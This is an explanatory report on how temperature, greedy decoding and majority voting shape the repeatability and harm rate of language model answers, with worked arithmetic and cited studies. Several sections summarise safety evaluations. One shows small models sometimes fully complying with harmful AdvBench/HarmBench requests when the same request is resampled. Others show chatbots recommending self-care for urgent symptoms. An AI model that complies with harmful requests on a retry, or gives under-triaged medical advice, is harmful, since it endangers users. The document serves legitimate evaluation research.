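# Decoding choices and the reliability of high-stakes answers from language models

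## What do decoding choices change, and what would count as a more reliable answer?

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts those scores into probabilities that sum to 1. A procedure called the *decoding rule* then picks a token to add to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The decoding rule is not part of the trained network, so the same model can give varied answers under one rule and nearly identical answers under another.

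The simplest decoding rule is sampling, which draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so two people who type the same question can get different answers. This variety is useful in a poem but less so when a parent asks how much of a painkiller a child can take. Several decoding rules give up variety in the hope of fewer bad answers. Whether they succeed depends on where the bad answers come from. Some errors appear in one sample and not in the next. A *consistent error* is a wrong answer that the model gives in all or nearly all samples, which leaves no better answer for a rule that only chooses among the model's own answers.

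### From scores to an answer

The usual dial is *temperature*, a number T that divides the scores before the softmax. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If three candidate tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature T = 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 they are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Lowering the temperature makes the top token more probable but doesn't change the ranking. As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1, so temperature 0 means *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most likely next token.

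Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, does not always produce the most likely answer. Suppose an answer can start with "Yes" (probability 0.6) or "No" (0.4), and that "Yes" has three equally likely continuations while "No" has one. Greedy decoding starts with "Yes" and produces an answer with probability 0.2, even though the single "No" answer has probability 0.4. In practice, greedy decoding also doesn't always produce the same answer each time. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gives two reasons why hosted models can vary between runs even at temperature 0: servers process requests in batches, and many models route each token through only some of their parts.

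*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced another way to limit which tokens can be sampled, called *top-p* or nucleus sampling. It keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold, then samples from that set. With a threshold of 0.9 and the T = 1 probabilities above, it keeps the first two tokens, which total 0.91, and discards the third.

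Temperature and top-p act on single tokens. *Majority voting*, or self-consistency, samples several whole answers and returns the most common one. *Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding* also samples several answers, but returns the one with the lowest expected loss when judged against the others.

### What makes a question high-stakes

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) defines an interaction as high-stakes when the context indicates that a model's outputs or actions could have substantial real-world consequences. Its examples include a general-purpose chatbot giving medical or investment advice. In the paper's training data, a complaint about negligence that endangers people on a construction site counts as high-stakes, and a quarrel over where to have dinner does not. The definition depends on the situation, not the answer, so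 a question about a drug dose is high-stakes even when the model answers it correctly.

The severity of failures matters as well as their frequency. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. They measure risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. They keep the resulting safety score out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would look fine in an average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are benign and some are catastrophic.

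Chat answers can be graded just as finely. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) used a judge model to rate each health answer on seven-point scales for the likelihood of harm, the severity of potential harm and the adequacy of safeguards, and then to give one overall safety score. A yes-or-no label for harm loses most of that detail but makes the arithmetic easy, provided the threshold for harm is sensible.

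### Measuring bad answers, confidence and usefulness

For each question, let p be the chance that a sampled answer is harmful. The *average harm rate* is the mean of p over all questions. It is the obvious number to report, but it doesn't show how the harm is spread. *Harmful-answer variance* describes that spread, both between samples on one question and between questions.

A more pessimistic measure is the *worst-at-k score*, the score of the worst of k answers to one question. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, had six models answer 60 clinical cases ten times each and computed the expected worst score among k of the ten answers. DeepSeek-R1 scored roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for k from 1 to 3 and about 0.4 at k = 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B lost two thirds of their score by k = 10. MedGPT did best but still lost about a third. The ranking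 warrants some caution because several of the paper's authors, including the first, work for the company that makes MedGPT, and DeepSeek-R1 was both the judge and one of the models tested. The models are also well behind today's. The general finding that a model with a decent typical answer can have a poor worst one is less open to dispute.

When answers are either right or wrong, the worst of k samples is right only if all k are right. *CARM* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, defines its version of the measure this way. Even if a model gets a problem right in 15 of 16 samples, the chance that 16 draws from those samples (with replacement) are all right is only (15/16)^16, or about 0.36. The measure covers only repeated sampling, and *CARM* warns against reading it as robustness to adversarial inputs.

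*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy: answers held at 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) puts a number on the mismatch. One sorts N answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers n_b:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\right|$$

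If half the answers have 90% confidence and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have 60% confidence and are right 60% of the time, ECE is 0.05. The *Brier score* is the mean of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily. At 90% confidence, a wrong answer scores 0.81 and a right one scores 0.01.

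A system can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. For example, a system that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence on every question has an ECE of zero. Its Brier score is 0.09, which could be lower if its confidence were higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but on one of their two benchmarks, a set of general-assistant tasks, the ability to tell successes from failures had not.

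These numbers mean little without a measure of *helpfulness*, the degree to which an answer gives people what they needed, because a chatbot that declined every question would give almost no harmful advice. Wang and colleagues therefore scored safety and effectiveness separately, with risk weights from 1 to 5, and the six models averaged 54.7% on safety and 62.3% on effectiveness. Lower temperature and voting also reduce *output diversity*, the amount by which answers to the same question differ. Diversity is useful beyond creative writing. For example, when unit tests can check a program automatically, ten different attempts are more useful than ten copies of the same failed attempt.

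### Two models with the same harm rate

Suppose two models each give harmful answers 10% of the time on a set of 100 questions. Model A has a 10% chance of giving a harmful answer to each question. Model B always gives a harmful answer to 10 of the questions and never to the other 90. A test that asks each question once will find about ten harmful answers from either model. If the test is run again, B will fail on the same ten questions, while A will fail on a different set.

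The law of total variance makes the difference exact. Let Y be 1 when an answer is harmful and 0 when it is not. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{E}[p(1-p)] + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The term E[p(1 − p)] is the variation between samples on the same question, averaged over questions, and Var(p) is the variation between questions. For A, p is the same for every question, so E[p(1 − p)] is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and Var(p) is 0. For B, p is always 0 or 1, so E[p(1 − p)] is 0 and Var(p) is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09.

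| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rate | 10% | 10% |
| Variance between samples | 0.09 | 0 |
| Variance between questions | 0 | 0.09 |
| Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten | 65% | 10% |
| Harm rate after settling on the most common answer | about 0% | 10% |

The 65% is 1 − 0.9^10. Decoding can repair A but not B, even though A looks much more dangerous when the models are judged by the worst of ten answers. On each of A's questions, harmless answers outnumber harmful ones nine to one, so choosing the most common kind of answer almost always gives a harmless one. This assumes that the harmless answers can be counted as agreeing with each other, which is easy for "yes" or "no" and harder for a page of advice. On B's ten bad questions, every sample is harmful, so the most common answer is harmful too.

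Measures of consistency rank A and B in the opposite order. Rabanser and colleagues score outcome consistency on a task as (2s − 1)², where s is the success rate over repeated runs. If a harmless answer counts as a success, A scores 0.64 and B scores a perfect 1. *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations* (2025) uses the *agreement rate*, the share of samples that give the most common answer, and treats values below about 0.8 as a sign that a model may be too variable for critical work. B would pass with 1.0. A high agreement rate is therefore evidence of repeatability, but it is little evidence about harm unless the most common answer is known to be a good one. Similarly, *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* of language models found that repeatability did not correlate with diagnostic accuracy on medical licensing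 questions and rare-disease cases.

B has one advantage over A, which is that its failures are predictable in principle. A confidence signal that identified the ten questions B gets wrong would have a perfect Brier score of 0, and the system could use it to refer those questions to a person. For A, no signal based on the question alone can score below 0.09.

### Moving variance without removing it

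The two terms always add up to m(1 − m), where m is the average harm rate. A decoding rule that doesn't change m therefore can't reduce the total variance. It can only convert variance between samples into variance between questions, which turns something like model A into something like model B.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example of true-or-false questions on which the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 1, the variance between samples is 1/6 and the variance between questions is 1/12. At temperature 0, the model is always right on the half of the questions where its chance was above 1/2 and always wrong on the other half. The variance between samples disappears, the variance between questions triples to 1/4, and the average score stays at 1/2. If the chances run from 1/3 to 1 instead, temperature 0 raises the average from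 2/3 to 3/4, because the model's chance of being right is above 1/2 on three quarters of the questions.

Real models show the same transfer. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found similar total noise at temperatures 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it came from variation between questions at 0.2 and between samples at 0.8. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 or more temperatures. Nearly all questions followed one of two patterns. The success rate either starts at 1 at temperature 0 and declines as temperature rises, or starts at 0, rises to a peak and then declines. On questions of the second kind, greedy decoding gives the same wrong answer every time. All of these data concern right and wrong answers, and although the algebra also applies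 to harmful answers, the proportions may differ.

Low variance isn't good in itself, either. A model that gave a harmful answer to every question every time would have zero variance of both kinds. To detect this, we have to measure how far answers are from the right one. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) do this by splitting a model's error into bias (the same wrong answer each time) and variance (answers that change from sample to sample), and reporting the share due to variance. In squared-error terms, that share is 90% for model A and zero for model B. Across the models they tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, the share rose as the models reasoned longer. This is mildly encouraging for fixing errors by resampling, at least on problems that need long reasoning.

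Resampling answers to the same prompt doesn't show how much they depend on its wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variance in correctness into differences between test items, between rewordings of an item, and between runs. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a study of 1,298 people who worked through medical scenarios, most of them with a chatbot's help. Two users described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar messages, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The chatbots were older ones, and chance in sampling, the small difference in wording, or both may have contributed. If the wording was the cause, ten samples of the response to the first user's message could all have recommended the dark room.

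## Does a lower temperature make harmful answers rarer or only more repeatable?

Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more alike. Whether it also makes harmful answers rarer depends on which answer the probability concentrates on. In experiments, harm rose with temperature in some models and didn't change in others. In the largest test of refusals, harm was lowest at the highest temperature.

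### Refusals

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, took 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and put each one to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The requests were plain ones, with no jailbreak text attached. Each model answered each request at four temperatures with five random seeds (a seed fixes the sequence of random draws), which makes 20 answers per request and 70,080 answers in all. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The *flip rate* is the share of requests whose label changes in at least one of the repeated runs. These are the flip rates over the five seeds at each temperature:

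| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

The average rises from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. Llama is the most sensitive of the four, while Qwen 3 hardly changes above 0.3. A developer who tests each request once at temperature 1 therefore gets a somewhat arbitrary result. When a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labeled Llama 3.1 8B's answers, a single answer at temperature 1 matched the majority label of five answers 90.3% of the time, compared with 98.7% at temperature 0.

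Many of the flips are mild. The average flip rate over all 20 answers is 24.9%, but it falls to 11.4% if partial help counts as a refusal. So in just over half of the cases, the model switched between refusing and helping a little, and never fully complied. Stability also varies by topic. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers share a label. By that standard, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. This is fairly reassuring about the most serious requests, although Larsen sorted the topics by keyword and only 15 requests were about self-harm.

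Greedy decoding shouldn't produce any flips, but some occurred at temperature 0, partly because the texts differed. Llama gave five byte-identical answers to 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. Some flips also came from the judge, Claude, which gave mixed labels even when all five answers were identical. This happened on 1 of 643 such requests for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. If the judge was as noisy on each model's other requests, it would account for about 51 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0, but only one or two of Llama's 45 or so. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1, which probably added to the noise.

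These results don't show that lower temperatures are safer. The share of answers that fully complied was lowest, at 3.0%, at temperature 1. Larsen suggests that sampling at this temperature may produce text too incoherent to count as help, which is plausible for small models. *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* (D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar breakdown in one model, Meditron3-8B. On 71 of 91 medical questions, the model's most common outcome at temperature 1 was no usable answer. Incoherence does no harm when the request is for bomb-making instructions, but it leaves a patient without help. Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical uses, and the case for this rests on stability, not on the compliance figures.

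In Larsen's counts, at least one of the 20 answers complied for 454 of the 3,504 request-model pairs. The 11.4% figure implies that about 400 pairs mixed compliance with less than full compliance, which leaves only about 50 that complied every time. Among the 454, the median expected number of attempts before the first compliance was 2, so the typical pair complied about half the time. This is a good argument against random sampling when attackers can ask again. But lowering the temperature to 0 could make such a pair comply consistently or not at all.

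The result was clearer for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested two small versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, at different temperatures and found that safety declined as temperature rose. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of requests on which all five sampled answers were safe fell from 30% to less than 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing top-p had no significant effect.

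The all-five measure, like any worst-at-k score, can fall even when the average harm rate stays the same, so it may exaggerate the change. But Jiang and colleagues also plot the average share of safe answers and say that safety degrades on both measures, so at least part of the drop seems to be a real increase in harm.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found different effects of temperature in two model families. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B further on ordinary instructions and answers, which weakened the models' refusals, and then gave the resulting models 440 unsafe requests at temperatures 0 and 0.7. The Llama models were always more harmful on average at 0.7, but temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral models. Even for Llama, the ranges over five training runs overlapped so much that a team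 with only one trained model might have concluded the opposite. In the most extreme case, two training runs that differed only in their random seed produced models with harmfulness scores of 0.73 and 0.82.

### How greedy decoding can raise the harm rate

Lowering the temperature can make harmful answers more or less common. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with one word each. On 90 of them it never gives a harmful answer, and on each of the other 10 it gives one with probability 0.6. Sampling at temperature 1 produces 6 harmful answers on average. Greedy decoding produces 10, because the most likely answer to each of those 10 questions is harmful. If the probability is 0.4 instead, sampling produces 4 harmful answers on average and greedy decoding produces none.

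Temperatures in between give intermediate results. When there are two possible answers and the harmful one has probability p at temperature 1, its probability p_T at temperature T satisfies

$$\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/T}$$

so lowering the temperature magnifies whatever lead one answer already has.

| Temperature | Harmful answers if p = 0.6 on 10 questions | Harmful answers if p = 0.4 on 10 questions |
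|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 0.25 | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 |

With five questions of each kind, the model gives 5 harmful answers on average at every temperature, and only the repeatability changes. The overall harm rate can therefore stay the same across temperatures while the rates on individual questions change a lot. To tell which column applies, a developer needs repeated samples of each question and a way to judge them, not just the average harm rate.

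With longer answers, greedy decoding can miss the most common answer. Suppose a user describes the symptoms of a brain bleed, and the reply starts with "Rest" 40% of the time, "Go" (to a hospital) 35% of the time and "Call" (an ambulance) 25% of the time. Six samples in ten send the user to emergency care, but greedy decoding starts with "Rest" and gives the dangerous advice every time. Temperature 0 therefore makes the harmful answer certain even though its probability is below one half. Greedy decoding can also give good advice that most samples don't give, so an experiment at temperature 0 is weak evidence about majority voting.

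### Clinical answers

The strongest evidence for temperature 0 in medicine comes from a test of GPT-4o. *Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy by a Leading Language Model* (2025) used four difficult emergency cases, each with and without physical examination findings. It collected 250 answers for each version of each case at each of five temperatures, 10,000 in total. With the examination findings, the leading diagnosis was right 100% of the time at temperature 0 and 89.4% at temperature 1. The average number of different diagnoses rose from 4.5 to 26.25.

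The decline varied widely between cases. Accuracy on a case of ascending cholangitis, an infection of the bile ducts, fell from 100% to 70.4%, but the model recognized carbon monoxide poisoning every time at every temperature. Even in the worst case, the right diagnosis was still the most common one at temperature 1, which is when greedy decoding works best. In a fifth case where the most likely diagnosis was wrong, greedy decoding could have produced 250 identical misdiagnoses. Ten thousand answers measure the variation between samples very precisely, but they come from four patients, too few to show how often the most likely diagnosis is wrong.

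*Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) found a case in which the model's most likely answer was wrong. The audit gave gpt-4o-mini Japanese descriptions of symptoms, paired with invented patients, and had it choose one of ten actions, from watchful waiting to calling an ambulance. Six of the scenarios were urgent, including a sudden severe headache that worsened with movement, a swollen face or lips with throat discomfort, and bleeding that was hard to stop. Nearly all of the urgent scenarios required at least a trip to an emergency department.

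When the temperature was lowered from 1 to 0, the average agreement rate on the urgent scenarios rose from 0.44 to 0.91 with one prompt and from 0.46 to 0.93 with another. The share of answers that recommended too little care stayed at 100% with the first prompt and rose from 99.7% to 100% with the second. At temperature 0, the most common recommendation for all three symptoms above was self-care.

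At temperature 1, the model's most common action came up in less than half of the runs, but almost all of the variation was between one inadequate action and another. A decoding rule can make harmful answers rarer only when the answers vary in whether they are harmful, not just in which action they recommend.

Harada's failure rate is probably a poor guide to how often a current chatbot would fail when giving advice in its own voice. The prompts told the model to behave like a layperson and to avoid diagnosis and treatment advice, so it may have been predicting what an ordinary person would do. It also filled in a separate field for timing, where it often recommended immediate action. And the model, gpt-4o-mini, is small and old. The comparison between temperatures is more reliable because both settings used the same prompts.

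### More repeatable, and more repeatably wrong

Multiple-choice questions make it easier to see where the answers go as temperature falls. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked each question ten times and called an answer consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times. On MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, two Llama models gave these results:

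| Model and temperature | Accuracy | Consistently right | Consistently wrong | Accuracy of consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, T = 1.0 | 61.6% | 43% | 7% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, T = 0.7 | 63.4% | 49% | 12% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, T = 0.3 | 64.5% | 58% | 22% | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, T = 1.0 | 80.5% | 78% | 16% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, T = 0.3 | 80.5% | 80% | 18% | 81% |

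Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 raised the smaller model's accuracy by about 3 points and its share of consistent errors by 15 points. The answers to about 30% of the questions became consistent, split evenly between right and wrong. The lower temperature therefore improved accuracy, but its main effect was to make answers more repeatable.

Lowering the temperature also makes repetition a worse guide to the truth. When the 8-billion-parameter model gave the same answer nine times out of ten, that answer was right 86% of the time at temperature 1 but 73% of the time at 0.3, because the model repeated answers much more easily at the lower temperature. On medical exam questions, the best models showed the same pattern. For most of the others, consistent answers were no more accurate at higher temperatures, though many of these models did little better than guessing.

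Temperature had little effect on the 70-billion-parameter model. It answered 94% of questions consistently even at temperature 1, and roughly four fifths of its errors were consistent. A published version of the study, *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (2026), likewise concludes that models with 50 to 80 billion parameters are far more consistent than small ones, which typically answer 50% to 85% of questions consistently. If larger models' errors are mostly consistent, changing the decoding settings can remove fewer of them. However, the two tests are public, and a model trained on their questions would also look consistent.

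D'Amario and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 91 questions about hormone disorders in children. They counted the questions on which a model gave the same answer in all ten runs. When the temperature fell from 1.0 to 0.3, the number that HuatuoGPT-o1-8B got right all ten times rose from 10 to 14, and the number it got wrong all ten times rose from 4 to 11. For Diabetica-7B, the number right rose from 3 to 13 and the number wrong from 7 to 16. At every temperature, Diabetica-7B had more questions it always got wrong than questions it always got right. These are hard questions for specialists, and the best of the six models got only 35% right under greedy decoding.

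### How repeatable are newer models?

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 realistic health conversations built with 262 doctors, includes a worst-at-k score. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that worst-case performance dropped by a third, even though leading models had doubled their average scores within a year. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* gives the averages as 0.32 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for o3. A loss of a third is close to the best result that Wang and colleagues found on their clinical cases.

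Newer models make far fewer errors on average. In later HealthBench results for urgent situations, OpenAI reports error rates of 20.6% for GPT-4o, 3.4% for o3 and 0.4% for GPT-5 with reasoning. These averages don't measure how bad the worst of several answers would be. Better training can remove an error that a model makes consistently, which a lower temperature would leave in place.

Users of consumer apps usually can't set the temperature. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots through their websites in July 2026, and asked each question again in a separate conversation about ten days later. Respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

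| Chatbot | Consistent between the two rounds | Major safety errors | Too little care advised, high-risk questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 94.0% | 3.3% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.3% | 6.0% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 84.7% | 10.0% | 22% |

The most consistent chatbot was also the safest, as one would expect if a stronger model gives correct answers more often and assigns them higher probability. But three chatbots are too few to establish a rule, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling, because the companies may have changed the models or their settings between the two rounds.

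The kind of question affects how stable a model's answers look. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) ran each model three times on 172 exam questions, in both Spanish and English, and on 52 written cases. GPT-6 Sol, with a medium amount of reasoning, gave the same answer all three times to every valid exam question, but changed its diagnosis in 6 of the 52 cases. Gemma 4 12B, a much smaller model, changed its diagnosis in 26. A model can therefore repeat its exam answers perfectly and still give unstable answers when it has to name the diagnosis itself, which is closer to what a worried user asks of it.

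Agents' results vary even more from run to run. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tests agents on tasks in electronic health records. GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of the tasks in a single run but only 28.0% in all three of its runs. If every task had the same 46.3% chance of success, it would have completed about 10% in all three, and if every outcome were fixed, 46.3%. The actual figure is between these because the model does some tasks reliably and succeeds at others only in some runs. Rerunning could help with the less reliable tasks if someone can tell which runs succeeded.

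### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

Greedy decoding involves no random draws, so any variation has to come from elsewhere. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, explained the main mechanism in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post that D'Amario and colleagues cite. The mechanism starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. For example, if a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, the result rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 again gives 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives a total that rounds to 101.

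A language model performs a huge number of such additions for every token, and the chip splits them into chunks to process in parallel. How it splits them can depend on how many requests the server is handling at once. Another user's request can therefore change the order of the additions for yours, which can change the last digits of the scores. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens have almost the same score, it can change which one ranks first, and the model then generates every later token from different text.

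Longer answers give this more chances to happen. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching, a 3-token answer would almost never change, but a 1,000-token answer would change 63% of the time. Real rates vary by model and text. D'Amario and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran one model with greedy decoding through two functions of the same software library. The answers began with identical tokens, then small differences in wording appeared, and some of these led to a different choice of answer.

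They also reran four models on a second computer, with the same prompts and decoding settings but a different graphics chip and a different version of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips. Between 25% and 55% of the greedy answers changed, depending on the model. Accuracy rose or fell by less than 5 points, within the margin of error, so the changes seem to have been about as likely to correct an answer as to make it wrong. This matters little for a benchmark score, but a hospital that had checked the answers to specific questions on one machine would have to check them again on the other.

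Results from greedy decoding on a developer's own test system may also differ from what users see. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared how often models repeated their answers through the developer API and through the consumer chat interface. On MMLU, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 97.6% for repeatability through the API and 90.7% in the chat interface. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, the scores were 95.9% and 77.5%. Claude Haiku showed smaller gaps and was slightly more repeatable in the chat interface on MMLU. Models can also change over time. The full set of tests in *GardenBench* (2026) costs less than $50 to run, so its developers can run the same prompts on the same models every day to catch any drift.

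Special software settings can keep the order of additions the same in every run, though they usually make the model slower. The output is then exactly repeatable, which helps when someone needs to investigate an incident but doesn't affect whether the answer is good.

### Loops

Very low temperatures can also stop a model from reaching an answer. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* showed that models tend to get stuck repeating themselves when decoding favors the most likely text. Each time a phrase repeats, the model assigns a higher probability to its appearing again.

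Suppose a model has just repeated a step in its reasoning, and at temperature 1 it has a 0.7 probability of repeating the step again and a 0.3 probability of moving on. The chance that it repeats the step ten more times in a row is 0.7^10, or about 3%. At temperature 0.5, the probability of each repetition rises to 0.84, and the chance of ten in a row rises to about 19%. At temperature 0, the model never stops repeating the step. These figures assume that the probability of repeating stays constant, so they understate the problem if each repetition makes the next more likely.

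Reasoning models are especially vulnerable because they may write thousands of tokens before they answer, often returning to an earlier step to check it. In its developer guide for Gemini 3, Google recommends keeping the temperature at its default of 1.0 and warns that lower settings may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. The usual settings for the reasoning models that Jiang and colleagues tested ranged from 0.6 to 1, and some providers have since removed the temperature setting from their reasoning models. Where the setting still exists, lowering it to 0 for the most serious questions could leave some of them unanswered.

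## When does majority voting remove errors, and when does it make them certain?

Majority voting returns the most common answer among the samples, whereas greedy decoding can return an answer that most samples would not give. Voting removes occasional errors in single samples when the most common answer is right. If that answer is wrong, voting returns it nearly every time, even though a single sample would sometimes have been right.

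### The procedure

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method under the name self-consistency. The system prompts the model to reason in writing before it answers, samples several responses to the same prompt, and returns the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. Despite the name "majority voting", the winning answer doesn't need a majority. Two votes out of five are enough if the other three go to different answers.

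Majority voting makes the output less variable by choosing the most common answer among samples that differ, so the temperature has to be above 0. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a study of agents that use software tools, treats voting as undefined at temperature 0, where all the samples coincide. Voting changes nothing when the samples already agree, and it also fails when they all differ, because no answer has a majority.

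Setting a temperature above zero doesn't guarantee varied outputs. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran Gemini 3 Pro at temperature 0.7 and got identical sequences of actions in more than 99% of runs. Explicitly setting top-p to 0.95 restored the randomness. A team that didn't check for this would have taken a majority vote over samples that were nearly all the same.

Majority voting differs from lowering the temperature because it counts only final answers and ignores the reasoning behind them. Suppose a model can reach a wrong drug dose by one line of reasoning, with probability 0.3, and the right dose by five different lines, with probability 0.12 each. The most likely single response is wrong, but the right dose has a total probability of 0.6. A rule that favors likely text will favor the wrong response, while a vote counts all five lines toward the right dose.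 *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) presents a sampling algorithm based on this difference. The algorithm concentrates probability on the most likely final answers, and on math and coding benchmarks this worked better than doing so for the most likely whole responses.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. With an odd number of samples n, the vote is right when more than half of them are:

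$$P(\text{vote right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

| Chance that one sample is right | Vote of 11 | Vote of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

As the number of samples grows, the majority answer therefore becomes almost certain to be right if each sample is right more than half the time, and almost certain to be wrong if each is right less than half the time. When each sample has a 0.4 chance of being right, drawing ten times as many samples makes the result worse.

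With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the probability. If it has probability 0.4 and six wrong answers have 0.1 each, a vote over 11 samples returns the right answer about 79% of the time. If it has probability 0.3, a single wrong answer has 0.5, and the remaining 0.2 is spread thinly over other answers, a vote over 11 samples returns the right answer only about 23% of the time, and votes over many more samples almost never do.

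Majority voting works well when wrong answers are scattered and badly when many samples share a misconception, so the accuracy of single samples doesn't determine the accuracy of the vote. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which 8 of 20 stored responses are right and the vote uses 9 drawn at random. If the 12 wrong responses all give the same answer, the vote is right 20.5% of the time. If they all give different answers, it is right 97.8% of the time.

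### Why the errors don't average away

The formula assumes independent samples. This is accurate for a single question, because each sample is a fresh draw from the same distribution. But all the draws share that question's p. Across a whole set of questions, a wrong first sample suggests that the second will be wrong too, because the question is probably a hard one. The covariance between two samples on the same question equals Var(p), the variance of p across questions.

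Majority voting removes only the variation between samples on the same question. Suppose that p, the probability that a sample is correct, is 0.6 for half of the questions on a test and 0.4 for the rest. A single sample is right half of the time on average, and so is a vote over any number of samples. With 11 samples, the vote is right with probability about 0.75 on the first half of the questions and 0.25 on the second, which raises Var(p) from 0.01 to about 0.064. As the number of samples grows, Var(p) approaches its maximum of 0.25, where the system is perfectly repeatable but still wrong on half of the questions.

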